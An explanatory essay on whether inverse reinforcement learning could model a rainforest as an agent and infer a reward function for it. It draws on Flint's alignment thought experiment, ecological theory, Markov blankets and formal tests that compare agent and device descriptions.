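# Whether a rainforest can be modelled as an agent and a value function inferred for it

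## The question and the ideas it depends on

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning in which researchers infer the goal something seems to be pursuing from how it behaves. They usually apply it to a person doing a task. Alex Flint, an independent researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to act as people would want), asked whether anyone could sensibly apply it to a rainforest.

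The question grew out of a thought experiment that Flint posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety. It describes a closed world containing a rainforest, the people who live in it, and many other animal and plant species. Someone plans to put a powerful AI into this world to help with disease, violence and ecological destruction, and to help the whole ecosystem flourish over the long run. But nobody knows what flourishing would mean here, how to weigh the welfare of one species against that of another, or how to measure welfare. Flint allows that welfare may not be the right thing to think about. The builder tries to avoid these philosophical questions by having the AI study some part of this world and work out what to do from what it finds there.

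Flint calls any system built on this plan an "extraction-oriented" AI. It examines one part of the world, extracts something from it, and then takes actions that affect the whole world based on what it extracted. The builder has to choose which part to examine (one person, a whole society or some other living thing, for example), what to extract (perhaps a goal, or just a way of behaving to copy), and how strongly the AI should act on the result. Textbook IRL is one combination, in which the AI examines a human, extracts a goal and pursues it as far as possible. With any combination, everything the AI later does to the forest depends on what that one part contains, and Flint doubted that a toe, a rabbit or even a human brain would contain what the builder needs.

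One reader suggested that a sufficiently advanced AI might infer something about human, rabbit or rainforest values even from the toe, and that the worry should be that it would find too much and pick out the wrong values. Flint replied by asking whether it would "make sense to model a rainforest as an agent" and then work backwards to its value function, and whether doing so would work out "in a way that we could look back on and be glad about". He said perhaps it would and perhaps it wouldn't, but he was more concerned with how anyone could tell that agents and values are the right terms to think in.

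In the thought experiment, the rainforest is the world the AI will act on, and the builder looks for an agent in it whose goals the AI could adopt. In the reply, the builder treats the forest itself as that agent and has the AI study it.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Flint's question uses terms from reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. The terms are easiest to follow with a single animal, such as an imaginary monkey in Flint's forest. The monkey sits in a fig tree with one ripe fig left. Another tree, one step away, has two ripe figs, but birds will have stripped it by the time the monkey finishes the first fig.

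The *state* is the full condition of the monkey's world at a given moment, including where the monkey is, which trees hold fruit and where the birds are. An *action* is something the monkey could do next, here staying to eat or walking across. The monkey never sees the whole state. An *observation* is what it sees and hears, and it may have to guess about figs behind the leaves. Its *policy* is its rule for what to do in each situation. A *reward function* gives a score to each state or step, for example 1 for every fig eaten and 0 for everything else.

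Researchers usually add two more ingredients. One is a rule giving the chance of each possible next state, given the present state and the action. The other is a discount factor, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward shrinks for every step of delay. States, actions, rewards, the rule for next states and the discount factor together make up a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of decisions over time. (The basic version leaves observations out and supposes that the agent can see the whole state.)

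An agent in this model tries to collect as much discounted reward as it can. The *value function* gives the total it can expect from a state *s* onward if it follows a policy π:

V^π(s) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s

With a discount factor of 0.9, staying is worth 1 to the monkey (one fig now, nothing afterwards) and walking is worth 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so it should walk. For a more impatient monkey with the same reward function but a discount factor of 0.4, walking is worth only 0.8, so it should stay.

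Flint used "value function" more loosely, for whatever the forest is pursuing, which is closer to what is technically called a reward function. If a storm brings down the tree with two figs, the value of walking drops at once from 1.8 to 0, but the reward for eating a fig stays the same. The value changes because a value function has the present state of the world built into it. An AI that is going to change the forest needs something that still applies after the change, which is a good reason to infer the reward function instead.

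A *system* is whatever part of the world is under study, before anyone has decided what kind of thing it is. Describing a system as an *agent* means saying that it chooses actions, based on what it observes, to reach a goal. Describing it as a *device* means giving a rule from inputs to outputs, without mentioning goals. The monkey can be described both ways, as an agent trying to get figs and as a device that makes certain movements in response to certain smells and a certain level of hunger.

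### From behaviour back to reward

Reinforcement learning derives behaviour from a reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) flips the problem, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* puts it, and tries to infer the reward from behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) defined the task as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They saw two uses for it: a machine could learn a skill from someone who already had it, or a scientist could find the reward function "being optimized by a natural system". Judging by the passages quoted in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they had human and animal learning in mind, but the mathematics doesn't require a natural system to have a brain.

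*Inverse RL and Reward Learning from Preferences*, a set of lecture slides by Brown, describes the difference between imitation and IRL as one between "How?" and "Why?". Imitation copies behaviour by learning which action goes with which situation, while IRL looks for the reason behind the actions. Knowing the reason helps to predict behaviour in new places. Someone who knows that the monkey is after figs can make a decent guess about what it will do in a part of the forest it has never visited, which someone who has only memorised its route between two trees cannot do.

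Behaviour does not yield a reward by itself, however. The observer has to add a *rationality assumption*, which much of the literature calls a behavioural model: a claim about how behaviour follows from reward. An IRL algorithm then runs that model in reverse, as *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) explains. The simplest assumption is that the agent always takes the best action. A common looser one, Boltzmann rationality, has the agent take better actions more often without always taking the best:

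P(a | s) ∝ exp( β Q*(s, a) )

Here Q*(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and acts optimally from then on, and β sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. It picks at random when β = 0 and nearly always picks the best action when β is large.

The patient monkey has a Q* of 1.8 for walking and 1 for staying. With β = 1 it walks about 69 times in 100, and with β = 5 about 98 times. An observer who doesn't know what the far tree is worth to the monkey can work backwards from its choices. She sees it walk 69 times in 100, and she assumes that the nearby fig is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. If she also assumes that β = 1, she concludes that the far tree is worth 2. If she assumes that β = 2, the same record gives her about 1.6. Her answer depends on both the behaviour and the β she assumes. According to *Supervised Reward Inference*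 (2025), methods that use only behaviour inevitably rely on strong assumptions of this kind.

Asking how reliably the monkey pursues its goal already assumes that it has one. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, made this point in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2018). He said that every learning method needs some bias to get from the cases it has seen to new ones, and that the bias in IRL is to model the system as accomplishing a goal. He described IRL as "building in this agent-based assumption into behavior modeling".

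Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that observed behaviour is directed at a goal. Hardly anyone would object to that assumption for a monkey, but whether it holds for a rainforest is the question in dispute. An IRL program given a record of the forest's "behaviour" will normally return some reward function, so that result alone is not evidence that the forest has a goal.

Later the same year, the podcast's host, Lucas Perry, came close to Flint's question when he raised the idea of applying IRL to the ecosystem of the whole Earth. He was interviewing Rohin Shah, another Berkeley doctoral student, in the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (2018). Shah answered that IRL assumes something is optimising. Anyone using it has to specify what that something is and what else it could have done.

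### What "coherent" might mean

People can easily talk past each other about whether it is coherent to model a rainforest as an agent, because "coherent" covers at least three different questions.

The *formal* question is whether anyone can write the model down. The model needs a list of states, a list of actions, and a reward function under which the forest's behaviour is optimal or nearly so. This requirement is easy to meet. Even a reward of zero everywhere meets it, as *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) notes, because every action then scores the same and whatever the forest does is optimal. A stone rolling downhill can be modelled this way too, with a reward that increases as the stone gets lower.

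Whether the model describes anything in the forest is a *descriptive* question, and a harder one. When a large tree falls, light reaches the forest floor, seedlings grow quickly, and the canopy eventually closes again. An observer could say that the forest acts to keep its canopy closed. She could also give a device description, that seedlings grow faster when light reaches them, and predict the same result. The goal description has to add something to the device description, perhaps by predicting what happens after a disturbance nobody has seen before.

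The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that treating a thing as having beliefs and desires is a stance that an observer takes in order to predict it. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) concludes that no observer-independent fact settles whether a system is an agent. Flint reads Dennett's idea the same way ("there is no fact of the matter about whether something really is an agent") and thinks the point has most force when people apply it to themselves. If that is right, the descriptive question narrows to how well describing a rainforest as an agent predicts its behaviour, compared with other descriptions.

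The remaining, *practical* question is whether anyone should act on the result, and accuracy does not settle it. Even a perfectly accurate reward function for the malaria parasite would give nobody a reason to help the parasite, though it would be useful to a doctor. People may also have excellent reasons to protect a forest that has no goals.

How accurate the inferred reward has to be depends on what it is for. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that when IRL is used only to imitate an agent, it doesn't fundamentally matter whether the inferred preferences are the true ones, as long as they help with the imitation, but that they have to be as faithful as possible when the aim is to understand what the agent wants. Flint's AI would also need an accurate reward, because it would do new things to the forest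 based on whatever it had inferred.

In the same Future of Life Institute interview, Shah advised, fairly confidently, against using IRL to infer even a human's utility function (a score for how good outcomes are) and then optimising it over the long term. He argued that people have no experience of the very different futures a powerful AI could bring about, so a function inferred from their present behaviour would go wrong there in unpredictable ways. He still thought IRL was useful for getting decent behaviour in the short term.

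Flint's wording doesn't fully separate these questions. "Make sense to model" could refer to the formal question or the descriptive one, and it is easy to answer yes to the formal one. "Be glad about" refers to the practical question and requires the gladness to come from looking back. This standard is *endorsement on reflection*, which means approval that survives fuller information and careful thought. A plan can win approval at first sight and still not meet this standard.

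### The steps of the procedure

To try this on a real rainforest and know whether to trust the result, a researcher would have to do roughly the following.

1. Draw a boundary around the rainforest and say what counts as its states, observations and actions.
2. Test whether the system inside the boundary is an agent, or whether a device description does just as well.
3. Choose a rationality assumption and infer a reward function from the behaviour.
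4. Look for a single quantity that the whole community of species minimises or maximises.
5. Work out whether organisms that compete with one another can still behave as one agent.
6. Compare the result with what the method has returned on other non-human systems.
7. Decide whether a rainforest's goals, if it has any, would matter morally.
8. Ask whether people would endorse the outcome on reflection if an AI acted on those goals.

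## Where the rainforest ends and what counts as its actions

An inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) program works from a record of a system's actions and observations. With a monkey, an observer can see where the animal ends, and so can distinguish what it does from what happens to it. With a rainforest, a researcher has to decide what belongs to the forest and what counts as its actions before there can be such a record.

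### Recycled rain, soil and people

The Amazon's rain shows how much depends on that decision. Winds carry moisture in from the Atlantic, and it falls as rain. Plants take up some of the water through their roots and release it as vapour through pores in their leaves. The wind carries the vapour further west, where it falls as rain again. The same water can repeat this cycle several times before it leaves the basin.

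If a researcher draws the boundary around the trees, the vapour they release is an action and the rain that reaches them from outside is an observation. If she extends the boundary to include the air above the canopy, the vapour circulates inside the system, as blood does inside a monkey. The forest's actions are then whatever crosses the new boundary, such as the moist air that blows out of the basin.

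She could also study a single hectare. Most of the vapour it releases falls as rain elsewhere, so the hectare seems to lose water and gain nothing. The Amazon as a whole gets much of its vapour back as rain, so releasing it looks more worthwhile. An IRL program that assumes sensible behaviour would have to account for the release differently in the two cases, and could easily infer different rewards.

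Soil microbes raise the same difficulty. Many Amazonian trees get phosphorus from fungi that live on their roots, and supply the fungi with sugar in return. Whether obtaining phosphorus counts as something the forest does or as good luck depends on whether the boundary includes the fungi. Rivers are hard to leave out because they bring sediment from the Andes and carry fish that spread seeds, but including them means including the mountains too.

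The forest's boundary also depends on whether its human residents count as part of it. People in the Amazon have planted and protected useful trees, such as the Brazil nut, for thousands of years, and have enriched the soil in many places. If they are part of the forest, a family clearing a garden plot is part of the forest's behaviour; otherwise the clearing is a disturbance, and the forest's behaviour is the regrowth that follows. A logging crew is even harder to classify, because the crew may live in the forest while the person giving the orders lives in São Paulo.

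### The ecologists' dispute

Ecologists argued about a version of this question long before anyone considered applying IRL to it. The American botanist Frederic Clements held in *Plant Succession* (1916) that a plant community is a kind of organism. In his account, after a fire or a clearing, one set of plants follows another in a regular order until the community reaches a mature state, which he called the climax. He compared this sequence to an organism's growth. His theory would suit an IRL researcher because it supplies a unit to study and an end state that the unit appears to be heading for.

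Henry Gleason, another American botanist, disagreed. In *The Individualistic Concept of the Plant Association* (1926) he argued that each species grows wherever its seeds happen to arrive and the conditions suit it. Plants share a place because their requirements overlap there, and the lines between communities on a map depend a good deal on who draws them.

On a mountainside, whole groups of species should disappear together where one community gives way to the next if communities are organisms, whereas each species should thin out at its own height if Gleason was right. When Robert Whittaker counted trees on the slopes of the Great Smoky Mountains in the late 1940s, he found mostly the pattern that Gleason's view predicts, and work of this kind turned many ecologists away from Clements. But it is stronger evidence against sharp edges between communities than against dependence between the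 species within them, since a fig species and the wasp that pollinates it need each other whether or not the species around them appear and disappear as a group.

The British ecologist Arthur Tansley offered a different unit in 1935, when he introduced the word "ecosystem" for organisms together with the soil, climate and other physical conditions they live in. On his definition, a rainforest's rain and soil are part of the system. Tansley also said that ecosystems overlap and interact, and that ecologists isolate them partly artificially in order to study them. The interactions are real, but an ecologist studying one ecosystem still has to decide where it ends.

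### Four commitments

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that this freedom affects every part of the idea of agency. They divide a definition by the philosophers Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde into four conditions. A system has agency if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in pursuit of that goal. To check each condition, an observer must first make a choice that the system itself doesn't determine. These four choices make up a *reference frame*.

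To explain the boundary, they borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which whether a stick counts as part of the person holding it depends on what she is doing with it. They concede that this condition could seem different in kind from the others, since drawing another boundary may just pick out another system, so they don't base their argument on it alone.

The source of an action depends on which causes the observer includes in her model. Hardly anyone would credit a wall with the action when a wrecking ball knocks it down, whereas a bird flaps its own wings. Abel and colleagues draw on work by Kenton and others on finding agents in causal diagrams to argue that one reasonable choice of variables can reveal an agent where another reveals none. In a model that includes leaf pores opening and closing, the trees seem to control the vapour. In a coarser model with only sunlight,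 soil water and vapour, the sun drives the water up through the trees, which act more or less as pipes.

An observer can attribute goals too easily, as with the stone rolling downhill in the previous section. Even a broken thermostat that always gives the same output could be said to have the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees. The observer therefore needs a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. Dennett's criterion of usefulness is one, and one way to apply it is to use tests that compare agent and device descriptions.

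The remaining choice is what counts as adapting. A tree that closes its pores whenever the soil dries out is adapting if any response to its surroundings counts, but not if the rule it follows must itself change. A forest in which drought-tolerant species gradually take over after decades of dry weather might meet even this stricter definition.

Abel and colleagues describe their case as purely philosophical. They don't precisely define a reference frame mathematically or formally prove that agency depends on one, although they think the materials for both exist. For each condition, they present a case in which two plausible frames lead to different answers, which is good evidence that the answer depends on the frame. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which is a stronger claim because it requires that there be no good reason to prefer one frame to another. They leave open how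 to choose between frames.

### How the boundary changes the values

*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) analyses the boundary mathematically, using the example of a program that learns to play video games from the images on the screen. Programmers commonly shrink the images first. They can treat the shrinking as part of the game or as part of the player, and the program behaves identically either way, but Q*, the value of each action under perfect play, will generally be different.

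Jiang's smallest example has two equally common situations and one possible action, which earns 1 in one situation and 0 in the other. A learner that can't tell the situations apart sees them as a single situation in which the action earns 0.5 on average.

Adding a second action turns the example into a toy forest. Suppose the soil is wet on half of all days. Opening the leaf pores yields 1 unit of growth on a wet day and 0 on a dry day, while keeping them closed yields 0.4 on any day. The action taken on one day doesn't affect later days. The forest does the best it can by opening its pores on wet days and closing them on dry ones, and it averages 0.7 units a day.

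Suppose two observers watch the same leaves but draw the forest's boundary differently. The first includes soil moisture among the forest's observations and finds that the forest behaves perfectly. The second leaves it out, so in her records the forest opens its pores on half of all days for no visible reason. Using the Boltzmann model from the previous section, she will conclude that opening and closing are worth exactly the same, unless she decides that the forest is acting at random. Even if she knew the true rewards, she would get the best policy wrong. Opening yields an average reward of 0.5 and closing yields 0.4, so without the soil moisture she would recommend keeping the pores open every day.

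Jiang points out that the average reward a fixed policy collects from the start doesn't depend on the boundary, because anyone can run the policy and add up the rewards. If both observers knew the true rewards, they would each get 0.7 for the toy forest, and the second would have to explain why this was higher than the 0.5 from her recommended policy. An IRL researcher can't make this check because she doesn't know the rewards.

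Jiang also shows that perfect demonstrations can be useless to a learner that sees less than the demonstrator does. An AI that watched the Amazon only by satellite could have this problem if the trees were responding to something in the soil.

### Relative or arbitrary

Velocity also depends on a frame of reference, but that doesn't make it arbitrary. A passenger sitting on a train is at rest relative to the carriage and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Once someone specifies the frame, her velocity has one correct value, which she can measure.

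Agency seems to be relative in the same way. If a researcher specifies the boundary, the causal variables, and the standards for meaningful goals and adaptation, then whether the Amazon qualifies as an agent depends on what the Amazon does, and she can be wrong about it.

But velocity can be converted from one frame to another by a rule, and so far agency has no such rule. Anyone who knows the train's speed along the track can convert the passenger's speed between the two frames. Nobody can take a reward function inferred with the Amazon's residents outside the boundary and calculate what it would have been with them inside. They would have to collect different data and infer the function again. Some quantities in physics are also the same in both frames, such as how fast two trains are approaching each other. Jiang's average reward for a fixed policy is a quantity of this kind, but Abel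 and colleagues offer nothing similar for agency itself.

So "relative" is the better word, but a reward function for a forest means little unless the frame is stated with it. A researcher could at least repeat the inference under several reasonable boundaries and see which results stay the same. If the answer changed depending on whether she counted people as part of the forest, an AI acting on it would be acting partly on her choice of boundary.

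### Markov blankets

It would be more satisfying to find the boundary in the data, and some researchers think statistics offers a way. A *Markov blanket* around a group of variables is a second group that screens it off from everything else. As *Understanding agency through Markov blankets* explains, other variables can act on the group inside only through the blanket. In symbols:

p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) × p(outside | blanket)

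In the monkey's case, the blanket might consist of the signals from its senses and the movements of its muscles. Someone who knew all of these would learn nothing more about the monkey's brain by looking at the figs, because the figs can affect the brain only through the senses. The variables that carry influence inwards are called sensory states, and those that carry it outwards are called active states. They closely match the observations and actions that IRL needs.

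The idea is central to the free energy principle, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others. According to *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021), a system in this theory must satisfy the blanket condition and use a constant supply of energy to hold a steady state for an appreciable time. A forest living on sunlight looks like a reasonable candidate.

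Rubin, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Future climates*, applied the theory to the whole biosphere. They wanted a precise version of the Gaia hypothesis, the idea that life and its surroundings together regulate conditions on Earth. In their model, the internal states are the metabolic rates of the biosphere, and the external states are the solar radiation at the Earth's surface. The active states are changes in the greenhouse effect and in albedo (how much sunlight the planet reflects). The sensory states are changes in global temperature driven by the oceans. If these variables form a Markov blanket, Rubin and colleagues can use the theory to describe the biosphere as inferring the state of the sunlight and acting to keep the climate steady. In this description, the biosphere does both by minimising free energy, which is roughly a measure of how badly a set of guesses fits the evidence.

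A similar model of the Amazon might treat the trees' metabolism as internal states and the Atlantic winds as external states, with a blanket made up of vapour as the active states and rainfall as the sensory states. That would answer the question about recycled rain. But the researcher would have chosen those variables herself, and the equation holds only if no influence bypasses them. Smoke from distant fires and sediment carried by rivers reach the trees by other routes. She could add these to the blanket, but she would then need some other criterion for deciding when to stop adding variables.

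Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2021), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, object to treating a blanket as a physical boundary. They distinguish two ideas that share the name. A "Pearl blanket", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is a property of a statistical model, and scientists use it to work out which variables they can ignore. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary between a system and its surroundings. Pearl blankets have a good scientific record, but it doesn't follow that Friston blankets exist. Bruineberg and colleagues compare the mistake to confusing a map with the territory, and they include the biosphere model in their list of the theory's ambitious applications. Using a blanket to show where a thing really ends requires additional philosophical premises, and the answer then depends mostly on those premises.

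Bruineberg and colleagues left room for a research programme that treats blankets as real boundaries, provided that it defends its extra premises. *There is no “inference within a model”*, one of 35 published commentaries on their article, argues that this programme is much less promising than they suggest, and that neither kind of blanket is the right tool for settling whether the mind extends beyond the head.

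A defender of the biosphere model could reply more modestly that scientists describe every boundary with some model, including a cell membrane, and that a Markov blanket is justified if it helps predict the climate. That seems fair, but it means giving up on a boundary that doesn't depend on a frame. Abel and colleagues mention Markov blankets as one way to specify the boundary that a frame needs.

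A Markov blanket, the statistical screen between life and sunlight, also doesn't answer two older objections to Gaia. According to *The Gaia hypothesis revisited* (de Castro and Lauer, 2025), scientists dismissed the idea of the Earth as a superorganism because it seemed to conflict with natural selection and because nobody could say clearly how one would arise. De Castro and Lauer propose a new theory to answer both objections.

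The choice of boundary can also introduce a judgment about people. *Resurrecting Gaia* uses the same theory and counts human behaviour that upsets the balance of the blanket states as "maladaptive or pathological". This treats people as a part of the system that can malfunction. If people were outside the boundary, the same behaviour would be a change in the environment, like a drought.

### Doing without the split

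Flint, who asked the original question, has also proposed a way to avoid much of this in *The ground of optimization*, which drops the division between the optimiser and what it acts on. The paper defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, even when disturbed along the way.

One of Flint's examples of an optimizing system is a computer program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still arrives at 1.414. Moving a billiard ball in mid-roll, however, will probably change where all the balls come to rest. A satellite pushed into a new orbit does not tend to return to the old one. A tree is an optimizing system because it can regrow after losing a branch or even its whole trunk. Flint thinks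 it makes no sense to ask which part of the tree optimizes and which part is optimized.

A one-hectare clearing in the Amazon, taken together with the forest around it, fits the definition fairly well. Fast-growing trees cover the ground first, and slower ones that tolerate shade come up beneath them. If a storm flattens the young trees, the process starts again and the canopy still closes. The basin of attraction contains the states from which the canopy can close, which are those with usable soil and living seeds within reach. Flint says that an optimizing system pushed beyond the edge of its basin "dies". A cattle pasture that burns every year and is far from the nearest forest may be beyond that edge.

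Flint's definition doesn't require anyone to decide whether recycled rain is an action or an observation. The outer boundary still matters, since the hectare on its own would have far fewer seeds to regrow from. The definition also assumes a physically closed system, which a forest is not. Flint suggests allowing for an outside source of power, and a model of the Amazon would also have to allow for water from the Atlantic.

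However, IRL needs actions to infer a value function. An optimizing system also need not be an agent, and Flint gives the tree as an example. A review published with *The ground of optimization* argues that Flint's definition leaves out learning, because an agent can steer towards its goal in many different worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in. The reviewer says that even runaway global warming would count as optimizing for higher temperatures under this definition.

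The definition also requires the target set to be small compared with the basin, though it is unclear how small. Flint uses this requirement to exclude the universe, which he says is at most an extremely weak optimizing system. The universe is drifting towards maximum disorder, but almost every possible arrangement of matter is already close to maximum disorder, so the target fills nearly the whole basin. A capped bottle of water also fails the definition, because the water just stays where it was. An old forest that remains an old forest is no better evidence of optimisation than the bottle, so regrowth matters as evidence.

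For a clearing, the target "some plants are growing here" would be too broad to be interesting. At the other extreme, an observer could wait to see where every tree came up, then claim that this arrangement had been the target all along. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page that reports that there is no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system, describes this move but doesn't treat it as a serious threat. Flint's definition excludes such a target, since a storm halfway through would have led to a different arrangement.

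That leaves a wide range of targets in between, and their size depends on how the observer counts the possible states. If she sorts land into bare ground, grass, scrub, young forest and old forest, a closed canopy takes up two of her five categories. If she counts arrangements of atoms, as Flint does for the tree, she has no practical way to work out what proportion have a closed canopy. The choice of target also affects whether the clearing counts as recovered. A closed canopy may return within a couple of decades, while the original mix of species can take more than a century.

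## Testing whether a system is an agent

Once a researcher has drawn a boundary around the Amazon, she can record its inputs and outputs, such as each month's rain, sunlight and soil moisture alongside the growth of the trees and the vapour they released. She can't tell from this record alone whether the system is an agent. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several tests, most of which build on Dennett's work.

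### Stones, thermostats and game-playing computers

Dennett contrasts the stance described in the first section, which he calls the *intentional stance*, with a *physical stance*. Someone who takes the physical stance towards an object predicts what it will do from the laws of physics and what it is made of. Someone who takes the intentional stance predicts that it will do whatever would satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true. The intentional stance is worth taking when it makes prediction easier or more accurate. (Dennett also described a design stance, which predicts a thing from what it is designed to do, but the formal tests leave it out.)

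*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples, including a falling stone and a thermostat. The stone follows a parabola, which Newton's equations give directly. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves unexplained why it takes that particular curve. The thermostat is a borderline case because describing it by a rule (if the room is colder than the setting, start heating) is about as simple as describing it by a goal (keep the room close to the setting).

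The remaining example is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It contains a neural network that can choose strong moves from the current position without looking ahead. A mechanical description of this network is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a good deal. A purely reactive system can therefore still be easier to predict when treated as an agent, so the fact that trees don't plan doesn't show that the intentional stance is useless for a forest.

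### Agents against devices

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's comparison into a calculation. They assume a system that receives an input and returns an output at each time step. They then list many possible devices, each of which assigns a probability to every output given what has happened so far. Each device *d* has a prior weight w_d, and the weighted average of all their predictions is the device mixture:

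M_d(outputs | inputs) = Σ_d w_d · d(outputs | inputs)

They build a second mixture from goals. For each candidate goal *u*, they work out how an agent pursuing it would behave if it usually took the best action but sometimes made mistakes, and they average over all possible rates of mistakes. This gives a policy π_u for each goal, and the weighted average of these is the agent mixture:

M_g(outputs | inputs) = Σ_u w_u · π_u(outputs | inputs)

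If agent and device were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is an agent:

P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

The calculation for the agents is a form of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), but it gives the probability that the system has a goal, whereas ordinary IRL infers what the goal is.

The method was tested on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device in this world is a table that gives a move for every combination of the triangle's last move and what is in the square ahead. There are 24 combinations and four possible moves, which allows more than 10¹⁴ tables. The device mixture learns from the path as the triangle moves. When the triangle first meets a combination, the mixture gives each move a probability of 1/4. If the triangle makes the same move the first ten times it meets that combination,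 the mixture then gives that move a probability of 11/14. An agent in this world is trying to reach one particular balloon by the shortest route.

Each mixture's score is its negative log likelihood, which is lower when the mixture predicted the path better. Each point of difference between two scores multiplies the odds in favour of the lower-scoring mixture by about 2.7.

| Path of the triangle | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
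|---|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| To a balloon by a long detour | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Following the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |
| Turning from one balloon to another, if agents keep one goal | 64.49 | 92.14 | Device |
| The same path, if agents can switch goals | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |

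When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the gap was 6.85, which makes the odds about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. This assumes that an agent and a device were equally likely at the start. Someone who had started with a one in 10,000 chance that it was an agent would still think it was a device, by about 11 to 1. Many ecologists would probably give a forest a similarly low starting chance of being an agent.

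The detour took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but the odds still favoured an agent by nearly 100,000 to 1 because hardly any accidental path would have reached that balloon. So even an inefficient forest could pass the test.

On the random path, guessing each move with a probability of 1/4 would have scored 138.63 (100 times the natural logarithm of 4), which is better than either mixture. The method still gives a 92 per cent chance of a device, because it compares only two descriptions and the device mixture scored slightly better than the other. Because of this weakness, a researcher studying a forest should also compare both descriptions with a crude forecast, such as the average for the time of year.

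The result also depends on which goals the researcher allows. Orseau and colleagues allowed only four, one for each balloon. They mention that someone might describe the wall-following triangle as wanting to avoid walls, but find this less appealing than the simple rule that it turns at each wall. Avoiding walls wasn't one of the four goals, however, so the scores don't compare that goal with the rule. In the last two rows of the table, allowing agents to switch goals reverses the result for the same path. A researcher testing the Amazon would have to write a similar list of goals, perhaps including a closed canopy, as much living matter as possible, or moist air. If the forest were pursuing a goal that wasn't on the list, the test could easily count it as a device.

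The choice of devices matters just as much. The devices in the grid could detect only the square ahead, whereas the calculation for the agents used a complete map. Ecologists have much better device descriptions of forests. Since the 1970s they have used gap models, computer programs that follow the growth, shading and death of individual trees after an opening appears in the canopy. A model that gives the forest the goal of closing its canopy might predict regrowth better than a crude rule about seedlings and light but worse than a gap model.

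In principle, a researcher could avoid choosing which devices to consider by including every device that a computer can simulate and giving longer programs less weight. But a program that contains a planner and a goal is also a device. Describing an agent as a device then adds only the length of the planner to the program, and the evidence for agency can't exceed the fixed amount set by that extra length, however long the record gets. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising slow programs. They note that this can make everything look like an agent, because the calculation doesn't penalise agents for the time they spend planning, so they propose a handicap for agents. These repairs are reasonable, but the odds that a borderline system such as a forest is an agent could depend on the size of the handicap.

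### A goal for every system

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) ask what happens when an observer can attribute any goal and any beliefs to a system. Their observer knows how the system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. She attributes to it some beliefs about its surroundings and the goal of making a certain event, called success, happen at least once. Her description fits if no other behaviour would have a better chance of success in the world the system supposedly believes in, which need not resemble the real one.

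Every system has at least one description of this kind, though it may be trivial. For example, the theorist can describe the forest as believing that success is equally likely whatever it does. This description is no more informative than the reward of zero everywhere from the first section.

A stricter test accepts a goal only if the system's actual behaviour is the *only* best way to pursue it. McGregor and colleagues prove that the systems that pass this test are exactly the deterministic ones, which always respond in the same way to the same history. A deterministic system passes because the theorist can attribute to it the belief that any departure from its actual behaviour would make success impossible. Even a falling stone passes, since the theorist can say it believes that it will fail if it leaves its parabola.

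A system that acts at random fails the stricter condition. Suppose a forest has a 50% chance of opening its leaf pores each day, and no other behaviour would do better. The forest's chance of success is an average over all the sequences this random rule could produce, so if none does better than the average, they must all do equally well. Keeping the pores open every day is one of those sequences, so it would do just as well as the random rule. The condition therefore separates deterministic systems from random ones, rather than agents from devices. A clockwork forest would pass, but a real forest might fail because the wind scatters its seeds by chance.

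The formal sense of "coherent" from the first section is therefore still easy to satisfy when the model has to include beliefs as well as a goal, and only the descriptive sense can be used to distinguish a rainforest from a stone.

I don't think McGregor and colleagues' result defeats the test in *Agents and Devices*, though they present it as a challenge to tests of that kind.

A description such as "it must do exactly this, then exactly that" is as long as a list of the behaviour, so a test that penalises longer descriptions would gain nothing by using it. But the test then depends entirely on these penalties and on the list of goals. McGregor and colleagues concede that their framework cannot rank one attribution above another, and they doubt that a belief that departing from the behaviour would be fatal would often usefully explain a real agent.

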